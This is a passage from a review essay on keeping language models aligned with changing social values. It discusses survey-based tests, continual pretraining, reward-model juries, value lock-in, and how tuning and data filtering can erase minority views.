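The improvement is harder to interpret because the researchers tried 324 ways of weighting the three vectors and reported the best for each year. Choosing the best weighting would require labelled examples from the new year, which the method is meant to avoid. Just lengthening or shortening the old vector, without using any newer text, also helped on many tasks.

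A blend would be most plausible for values that changed steadily from one survey to the next. If support for a policy was 40% in one survey, 60% in the next and 40% again in the third, a blend of the models for the first and last surveys would probably stay near 40% and miss the peak.

The arithmetic also doesn't produce one model that covers every period. When the researchers averaged the vectors for all years of the political task, the smallest T5 model scored 0.61, compared with 0.71 for the best single-year version and 0.79 for the model trained on all the years together. This is a serious drawback because a model with good change alignment has to describe many dates.

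### Updating the jury instead of the model

Post-training can also go out of date, because the people whose judgements shaped a model gave them at a particular time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, worries that this could cause value lock-in, where a technology that does not change with society preserves one period's norms. Freedman's example is an AI built in 1956 with its makers' values and still in wide use today.

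Freedman's solution leaves the language model unchanged and updates a "jury" that chooses among its answers. Each juror is a reward model, a small program that predicts how much a particular person would like an answer. The jurors all use the same few basic scales, but each has its own weights for them. The language model generates several answers, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, developers ask new people to compare a small number of answers and calculate only those people's weights, which takes far less work than retraining.

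If developers recruit jurors at regular intervals and keep the last ω groups, the distance between the jury's values and the population's has an upper limit:

distance ≤ error in estimating each juror + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ ÷ 2

Here δ is the most the population's values can move between consecutive recruitment rounds. The last term reflects the average time since the jurors were recruited, which is (ω − 1) ÷ 2 rounds. With five groups and a δ of 0.02, the term is 0.04. Keeping only the newest group would reduce the term to zero, but a smaller jury has a larger sampling error.

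So far, the method has been demonstrated only with simulated people. Freedman set by hand how much people in the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries cared about six moral concerns, including equality, loyalty and purity. After 20 comparisons per person, the estimated jurors ordered pairs of answers correctly 86 to 91% of the time. This is a check on the calculation, because the simulated people differed only along the six scales the system already had.

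The formula measures distance only along fixed scales, so it would miss any change in values that those scales don't capture. The method also governs only which answers a system gives, so a model with a well-chosen jury could still describe Canada as it was in 1999.

### Training on newer text

Continual pretraining resumes a model's original training with more recent text. It takes much less computing than starting again, but a model that trains only on new text gets worse at predicting older text, a problem known as forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old text back in.

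*TiC-LM* compares these options using its 114 monthly web crawls. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the crawl from May 2013, then updated it on each of the 113 later crawls. They also trained models from scratch at roughly two-year intervals in the crawl dates.

The table shows each method's prediction error relative to a model trained once on all the months. Lower is better, and 0.08 corresponds to a perplexity about 8% higher.

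| Training method | Text from earlier months | Text from the latest month | Text from later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| New model every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on new text alone gave the best results for the latest month and the worst for earlier ones. Using equal amounts of text from every month nearly eliminated forgetting, but by the last update less than 1% of the text was new. Making half of the text new was a good compromise. With an adjustment to the size of the training steps, this mix roughly matched the retrained models on old text and beat them on new text, using 2.6 times less computing.

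The best mixture of old and new text depended on the subject. Replaying older text improved predictions for a mathematics forum, where old answers remain useful, but worsened them for Stack Overflow, a programming forum where advice dates quickly. On Stack Overflow posts from the latest month, the relative error was 0.045 after training on new text only and 0.087 after training on equal amounts from every month.

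The experiment did not cover values, which don't fit either pattern neatly. A model has to give the newest text the most weight to answer questions about Canada today, but it also has to retain what it learned from older text to answer questions about Canada in 1999. Replay protects the older picture, but without dates on the documents, it could also pull answers to undated questions towards the past. *TiC-LM* suggests adding timestamps to training documents, which seems especially promising for values because a model could then learn that two conflicting opinions belong to different years.

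Frequent updates would not remove the delay entirely. Models often predicted the facts in a given month's Wikipedia best after training on crawls from years later, even when older data was not reused in training. The researchers think the crawls may pick up changes to Wikipedia late. Text that reflects a change in values could take at least as long to build up.

### Forecasting the next survey

All these methods rely on evidence that values have already changed. Pi and colleagues instead trained models to predict the next survey from the last one. They used Waves 5, 6 and 7 of the WVS, with Chinese interviews from 2007, 2012 and 2018 and American ones from 2006, 2011 and 2017.

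Each wave has a new sample of people, so the researchers followed groups defined by sex, age, education and income. After they dropped the smallest groups, 28 remained in China and 23 in the United States. For each group, they recorded the most common answer to questions used in all three waves, 98 in China and 111 in the United States.

A model learned to predict a group's Wave 6 answer from its Wave 5 answer, and was then tested on predicting the Wave 7 answer from the Wave 6 answer. A second version also received accounts of three relevant events, chosen from a pool of 595 American or 1,107 Chinese events. The score gives full credit for the right option and partial credit for near misses on ten-point scales.

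| Model | China, group description only | China, trained with past answers | China, with events too | US, group description only | US, trained with past answers | US, with events too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 66.1 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.8 | 71.2 | 81.8 | 52.3 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 53.0 | 63.8 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5 | 53.1 | 77.4 | 52.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
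| Mistral-7B | 43.9 | 60.2 | 72.0 | 52.7 | 68.7 | 72.4 |

The largest gain over the group description alone was 30.9 percentage points, for Llama on Chinese groups. The models also did well on questions that were missing from Wave 5 and therefore from their training. The full method scored 72 to 87 on these questions in China and 66 to 77 in the United States. In China, events added an average of 2 points on these questions, compared with 15 on the questions used in training.

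These gains probably overstate how well the models forecast change. The models in the "description only" columns were not given the group's previous answer, which is a strong clue because a group's most common answer tends to persist. With that answer in the prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 67.3 on Chinese groups without training and only 71.2 after training.

There is no comparison with a simple rule that always repeats the last survey's answer. Saha and colleagues' figures on how often the most common answer changes imply that this rule would be right for about 74% of their pairs, many of which span more than six years. The best forecasts score around 80, which is not far above that. The comparison is rough, since small groups change their most common answer more often by chance, while partial credit would help the simple rule.

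Some of the groups are very small. One group of older Chinese men had 6 people in Wave 5, 9 in Wave 6 and 13 in Wave 7. The American group that changed most, young women with mid-level education and high incomes, had 7 people in Wave 6 and 18 in Wave 7. One person can decide the most common answer in a group of 7. Pi and colleagues conclude that American groups are more volatile than Chinese ones and that younger groups are more sensitive to outside changes, but sampling noise could explain part of both patterns.

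The models also had information that a real forecaster would lack. To predict American answers in 2017, they received events from 2012 to 2016. They had also learned from text written after 2017, which may have included the survey results. The experiment therefore reconstructs the past, and its score is weak evidence of how well the method would predict a future survey.

### Why extending a trend is risky

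Even a forecast made in good faith can be wrong if a society's values reverse direction. Daryani and colleagues mention two examples. Several former Soviet countries moved towards survival and traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. In some rich democracies, the spread of self-expression values provoked a traditionalist reaction among the generations that did not share them.

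The error from getting a reversal wrong is easy to calculate. Suppose the average answer to a question rose by 0.10 between the last two surveys. The table compares two simple forecasts for the next survey.

| What happens next | Error from repeating the last survey | Error from extending the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion stays put | 0 | 0.10 |
| Opinion rises by another 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Opinion falls back by 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

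If opinion always moves by the same amount in either direction, extending the trend is better on average only when the trend is more likely to continue than reverse. Among the countries whose paths Daryani and colleagues could classify, ten moved consistently in one direction and six reversed, which slightly favours extending the trend. But doing so would produce the largest errors in the six countries that reversed.

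Information about events such as an economic collapse could help, but a forecaster in 1989 would still have had to foresee the collapse. The models trained by Pi and colleagues also could not have learned about reversals, because they learned from only two surveys and it takes at least three to observe a reversal.

### A test that would show success

The clearest test would update a model without the newest survey wave, then compare its estimates with the results. Researchers could do this with Wave 8 of the WVS, using a model whose training ended before any Wave 8 results came out. They would keep one copy unchanged, update others with steering, tuning or newer text, and ask every copy to estimate the survey percentages in each country. They would publish these estimates before the WVS released its data.

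Another copy of the model should train on the same amount of older text. If it improved as much as the copy trained on newer text, the improvement would be due to extra training rather than more current information. A test of forecasting would also have to exclude all text from the Wave 8 interview period, whereas a test of updating should allow it.

Once the results were out, the researchers would sort the questions for each country into three groups and score each group separately:

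- **Stable:** opinion moved by no more than 0.03 between Waves 7 and 8. A good update should not invent a change.
- **Changed:** opinion moved by more than that without undoing an earlier change. The updated model should come closer to Wave 8 than both the unchanged copy and the Wave 7 percentages do.
- **Reversed:** opinion moved one way between Waves 6 and 7 and back again by Wave 8. The updated model should beat both of the simple forecasts.

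Answers to most questions change little between surveys, so a model that repeated Wave 7 would score well on average while missing every large change.

The reversed group needs a stricter threshold because chance can create false reversals. If the Wave 7 sample happened to include too many supporters of army rule, support would seem to rise in that wave and fall in the next, even if nobody had changed their mind. Requiring both movements to reach 0.10 would remove most such cases but leave fewer questions to test.

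Researchers could try a smaller version without waiting for Wave 8. They could train a model on the *TiC-LM* crawls up to the end of 2016, update it with those from 2017 and 2018, and compare the model before and after the update with Wave 7 results from the countries surveyed in those two years. The crawls would predate the full Wave 7 results, so the model could not have copied them. A model of that size might not give sensible percentages, so the researchers would first have to check that it could reproduce the answers to an earlier wave.

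## Can a model be brought up to date without erasing minority views?

A model that isn't updated as a society changes may keep repeating norms that most people have dropped. But if developers tune it to the latest survey, it may learn only the new majority's answer. Minority views are equally easy to lose this way whether a tenth of the country has just adopted them or a tenth still holds them.

### How an old model could hold a society back

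Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, gave an early account of value lock-in, using mostly examples about words. English speakers used to call an unnamed doctor "he" by default and now often say "they", and LGBT people turned "queer" from a slur into a name for themselves. A model that kept producing the older usage could hinder such changes. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that developers must keep updating a model with newer and broader data, unless they want it to represent one community at one time.

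They also describe a feedback loop in which a model repeats a common norm, people pick it up, and their writing becomes training data for the next model. In 2021 they raised this as a possibility but had not measured it.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, put the loop into mathematical form. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number, and each person makes their own imprecise measurements. The system pools everyone's estimates and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimate, so they count that estimate twice. The system then learns from their inflated confidence. If λ₁ is the weight the system gives each person and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the system, the group settles on a wrong answer when:

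(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The people in the model also never talk to each other. Most importantly, the number they are estimating has a correct value and never changes, unlike a society's values. The result shows how false confidence could spread, but not that a society's views would stop changing.

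The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised all their views. On each of four political and social topics, their views ended up bunched near one end of the scale. The setup probably caused some of this bunching, because the instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the same model played both the people and the authority.

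Results from real conversations were less clear. The researchers studied a year of messages from about 167,000 users of a website that offered ChatGPT, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version, though one of these results was much weaker on other measures. An analysis of the heaviest users gave results in the same direction on six measures, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred. People may bring different questions to a new version without having changed their beliefs.

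Developers now release models often, which eases the worry that a single old model will lock in a society's norms, because its outdated picture of society can last only until the next update. Outsiders have little information about how often updates happen, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). But frequent releases don't break the feedback loop, because each new model can learn from people whom the last one influenced. If the drops in variety at version switches are real, they suggest that new releases could even speed up the loop. A new release also helps only if its picture of society is newer, and Saha and colleagues found little sign of that in the two pairs of models they compared.

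The loop requires people to adopt opinions from a model, and experiments show that they can. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. When an assistant's autocomplete suggestions favoured one side, people's opinions in a later survey moved towards that side. Participants didn't notice the change, and telling them about the bias before or after the task did not reduce it, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

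*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots arguing from a political stance also shifted the attitudes of its 336 participants. Moderates seemed the easiest to persuade, while people with more extreme views may have become more entrenched. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 83 people that opinionated chatbots influenced participants' positions.

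In all of these experiments, the researchers made the AI take a side. A model that is only a few years behind public opinion would probably influence people much less strongly, and none of the experiments tested whether such a weak influence slows a change in values.

### An average can hide two camps

The opposite danger is easiest to see in a divided country. Suppose that 40% of people strongly agree with a statement, 10% agree, 10% disagree and 40% strongly disagree. A model says that 25% would choose each answer. If the answers count as 1 to 4, both averages are 2.5, so a researcher who compared averages would find no error. The normalised Wasserstein distance does detect one:

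(|0.40 − 0.25| + |0.50 − 0.50| + |0.60 − 0.75|) ÷ 3 = 0.10

Even this error looks small. Saha and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it came within 0.10 of the survey, and the model's answer is right at that limit. Yet in the model's answer, the share of people with strong views has fallen from 80% to 50%. A model fitted to averages can look up to date while understating how many people hold strong views on both sides.

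This is a case of under-dispersion, where a model's answers vary less than the population's. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that it is common. Models learn to favour likely continuations, and tuning on human ratings can reduce variety further. Even when a prompt names a group, the answers may capture only the group's average.

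### Tuning on a survey can flatten the answers

*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested how tuning on survey data affects this variety. The researchers used six small models and answers to 31 questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey in 14 countries, including China, Nigeria and the United States. They tuned each model on the answers of 20 people per country. The models then answered as 80 people per country, each described by age, sex, education, social class and other details. The researchers also tuned a second version of each model without the American and Australian data.

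The alignment score measures how close a model's answer is to the answer of the real person it is imitating, with partial credit for near misses. It rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100 across all six models. The diversity score measures how much the answers differ between people from different countries, and it fell sharply. The table shows the range across the models, with both tuned versions in the last column.

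| Measure | Real people | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 50% | 39 to 42% | 46 to 58% |
| Number of different options chosen | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 |

After tuning, the models often gave the same answer for almost everyone, and it wasn't always the majority's answer. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of real people said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "not very much" every time. That answer is a safe choice because it is close to most of the others.

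The alignment score itself rewards this kind of caution. In the divided country above, a model that answered "agree" for everyone would score:

1 − (0.40 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 2) ÷ 3 = 0.57

A model that reproduced the 40/10/10/40 split exactly, but couldn't match the views to the people who held them, would score only 0.51 on average. A developer who used this score to choose between the models would pick the one that erased both camps.

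The experiment may overstate how much the models lost, because the researchers had them always give the most probable answer. If a tuned model assigned 60% to one option and 40% to another, it would choose the first every time, so the minority view would never appear in its answers even though the model still gave it a 40% probability. The untuned models followed the same rule and gave more varied answers, but some of that variety could have been arbitrary.

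Zhang and colleagues also warn that tuning harms groups that models already serve badly, citing the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched worst. But the results for this group are mixed. After tuning on data from all 14 countries, its score rose in three models and fell in three, with the largest fall from 51.5 to 37.6. When the researchers left out the American and Australian data, the score fell in all six models, the opposite of what one would expect if Western answers were crowding out Nigerian ones.

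The study tested only one tuning method, on small models, but that method is roughly what a developer might use to update a model with a new survey wave. Tuning raised the usual measure of success but removed most of the variety in the models' answers.

### Putting the variation back

A different approach starts with individual people. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned each WVS respondent's answers to the questions behind the cultural map into a short description of that person's values. The respondents came from ten countries, including Ghana, Japan and Sweden. A model then read one description at a time and gave the probability of each answer to 35 other survey questions. The researchers averaged these probabilities over many people to produce an estimate for each country.

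For most combinations of the twelve models and ten countries, this method predicted the average answer better than naming the country or describing people by age, education and similar traits. The largest improvements were for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. The method should also help with updating. When a new survey wave comes out, researchers can replace the old respondents with new ones without changing the model, and a view held by a tenth of respondents will appear in about a tenth of the descriptions.

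The answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. The simplest way to spread out a model's answers is to raise a setting called the temperature, which makes the probabilities more equal. But this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Their correction adds a second term that pulls it back:

new probability of answer k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × k)

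T is the temperature. The researchers chose T by comparing the variation in the model's answers with real variation on the other questions, then set β to keep the average unchanged. The hypothetical example below uses a T of 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's original answer | 5% | 70% | 20% | 5% | 2.25 |
| Higher temperature only | 13% | 48% | 26% | 13% | 2.39 |
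| With the correction | 17% | 51% | 23% | 9% | 2.25 |

The variance nearly doubles, from 0.39 to 0.71, while the average stays the same. In the experiment, the variance of the corrected answers was much closer to that of human answers.

The correction can widen a distribution but can't split it into two camps. Suppose a model gave everyone in the divided country the same middling distribution of answers, such as 10/40/40/10. Raising the temperature could flatten it toward 25/25/25/25, but could never make the extreme answers more common than the middle ones. Two camps can appear only if the model answers differently for people who are described differently. A model could therefore have the right amount of variation overall and still attribute views to the wrong people.

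### Whose writing survives the filters

The filters that clean web data don't treat all writers alike, so developers who update a model with newer text face a problem before tuning begins. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. A program identified it in at most 0.18% of the documents in any collection.

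Filtering is part of the reason. C4, a widely used collection, excludes every page that contains a word from a list of banned terms. The paper's counts imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those a program had identified as African American Language. The researchers also tested 16 newer filters that use models to classify text by language, quality or offensiveness. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

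The amount of authentic text is probably even smaller than these figures suggest. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found recognisable features of African American Language in fewer than half the documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The annotators thought 51% of the documents with these features in the filtered collection were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media.

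Deas and colleagues did not measure opinions, and people who share a language variety do not necessarily share values. But if filters remove what a community writes, a model has to learn about that community from what other people write. Running the same filters on a new crawl would update the model's description of the community but leave it just as one-sided. A filter designed to remove outdated attitudes could have a similar effect on older people, who may still hold some of those attitudes.

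### Three ways to serve many views

Preserving minority views can mean several things. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three targets for a model:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model adopts the view of a group or outlook that the user names.
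- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

In a country where support for opening shops on a religious day of rest had risen from 40 to 70%, for example, a model with the first target would explain both positions. A model with the second would explain observant believers' view if asked for it. A model with the third would favour opening in 70% of its answers. The table shows how a model with each target would treat three groups whose views an update could erase.

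| Target | Older people | Religious minorities | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable answers | Included while their view still counts as reasonable | May fall below the required level of support | Included only if developers look beyond residents |
| A stated group's view | Included on request, with plenty of survey data | Included on request, but with little data | Included on request, with hardly any data |
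| The population's distribution | Included in proportion, so their share shrinks as they die | Rarely appear | Missing if the survey covers only residents |

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses. Presenting a range of views can give a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Adopting a group's view can reduce its members to a stereotype, especially if the group is small. In a typical WVS sample of 1,200 people, a religious minority of 3% would have about 36 members. If half of them gave a particular answer, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Matching a population's views repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

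A model can also match a population overall while badly misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swapped the two figures would still correctly report 50% for the country, but it would be wrong by 60 points about each group. If the groups were the old and the young, the model would reverse the generation gap, and comparing it with the overall result of a national survey would not reveal the error.

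Research on the three targets is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that had both a clear target and real human data to test it against. Of these, none of the studies on presenting a range of views had checked separately whether the range covered the views of a particular country or subgroup. Developers are already training models to present such a range. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes training a single small model to present several perspectives. But there is little evidence on whether older people or religious minorities would recognise their own views in the models' responses.

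For questions about what a society thinks, it is probably best to match the distribution of opinions separately for each age group, religion and region with a large enough sample. Requests for advice are different because the user usually wants reasons, not an answer drawn at random from the population.

### Should a model follow present opinion at all?

Bringing a model up to date is less obviously good when a society has become less tolerant. Suppose 70% of a country's people say in one survey that they would accept a neighbour from a minority religion, and only 45% say so in the next.

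If someone asks what people in the country think, the model should give the current figure, 45%, and preferably add that it used to be 70%. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls matching a population's beliefs a descriptive approach. A model can describe beliefs accurately without approving of them. Members of the minority have the most to lose from a flattering answer, since they may be using it to decide where to live.

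If someone asks whether to sell their house to a family from that minority, a model that copied public opinion would advise against it more than half the time. The dispute is about this second kind of question.

People who want models to follow present opinion can argue that nobody elected the developers. They can add that any other standard is also somebody's opinion, fixed when it was written down, which is how value lock-in starts. Pourdavood's finding that Claude's answers often fall outside the range of national averages shows how far a model's answers can be from those of its users. Opponents can reply that majorities have approved of terrible things, and that a model that followed opinion in a slaveholding society would have defended slavery. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues argue that merely following values as they change still tends to reinforce the status quo, including wrongs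 that most people don't yet recognise.

Their alternative is for models to learn from history how morals improve and to anticipate the next improvement. The abolition of slavery makes this attractive, because a model that adopts a view only after the majority does will always be late. But their test measures progress by how close a model comes to the values of later centuries, so it counts any later change as an improvement. By that standard, a model that correctly predicted the fall from 70% to 45% would be credited with moral progress.

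Another option is to set some limits that public opinion can't move. Sorensen and colleagues would let developers rule out some answers as unreasonable and refuse to adopt some outlooks, such as hateful ones. The case for limits is that a minority most needs protection when the majority turns against it, which is when protection that depends on public opinion could disappear. But someone has to choose the limits, and they can become outdated. That is a good reason to keep them few and review them, but not to give them up.

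A model could also set out the range of views and endorse none of them, which leaves the decision to the user and limits the developers' influence. However, someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and some questions don't allow a purely neutral answer. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. Many families fit this description, but using it as a definition implies that single parents and same-sex couples don't have families.

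These positions also affect who counts as out of date. When a society becomes more tolerant, the people with old-fashioned views are mostly those who object to the change. In the country where acceptance fell to 45%, the tolerant view is the old-fashioned one, and the people who still hold it are now a minority. A developer who discarded older opinions to keep the model current would erase that minority's views first.
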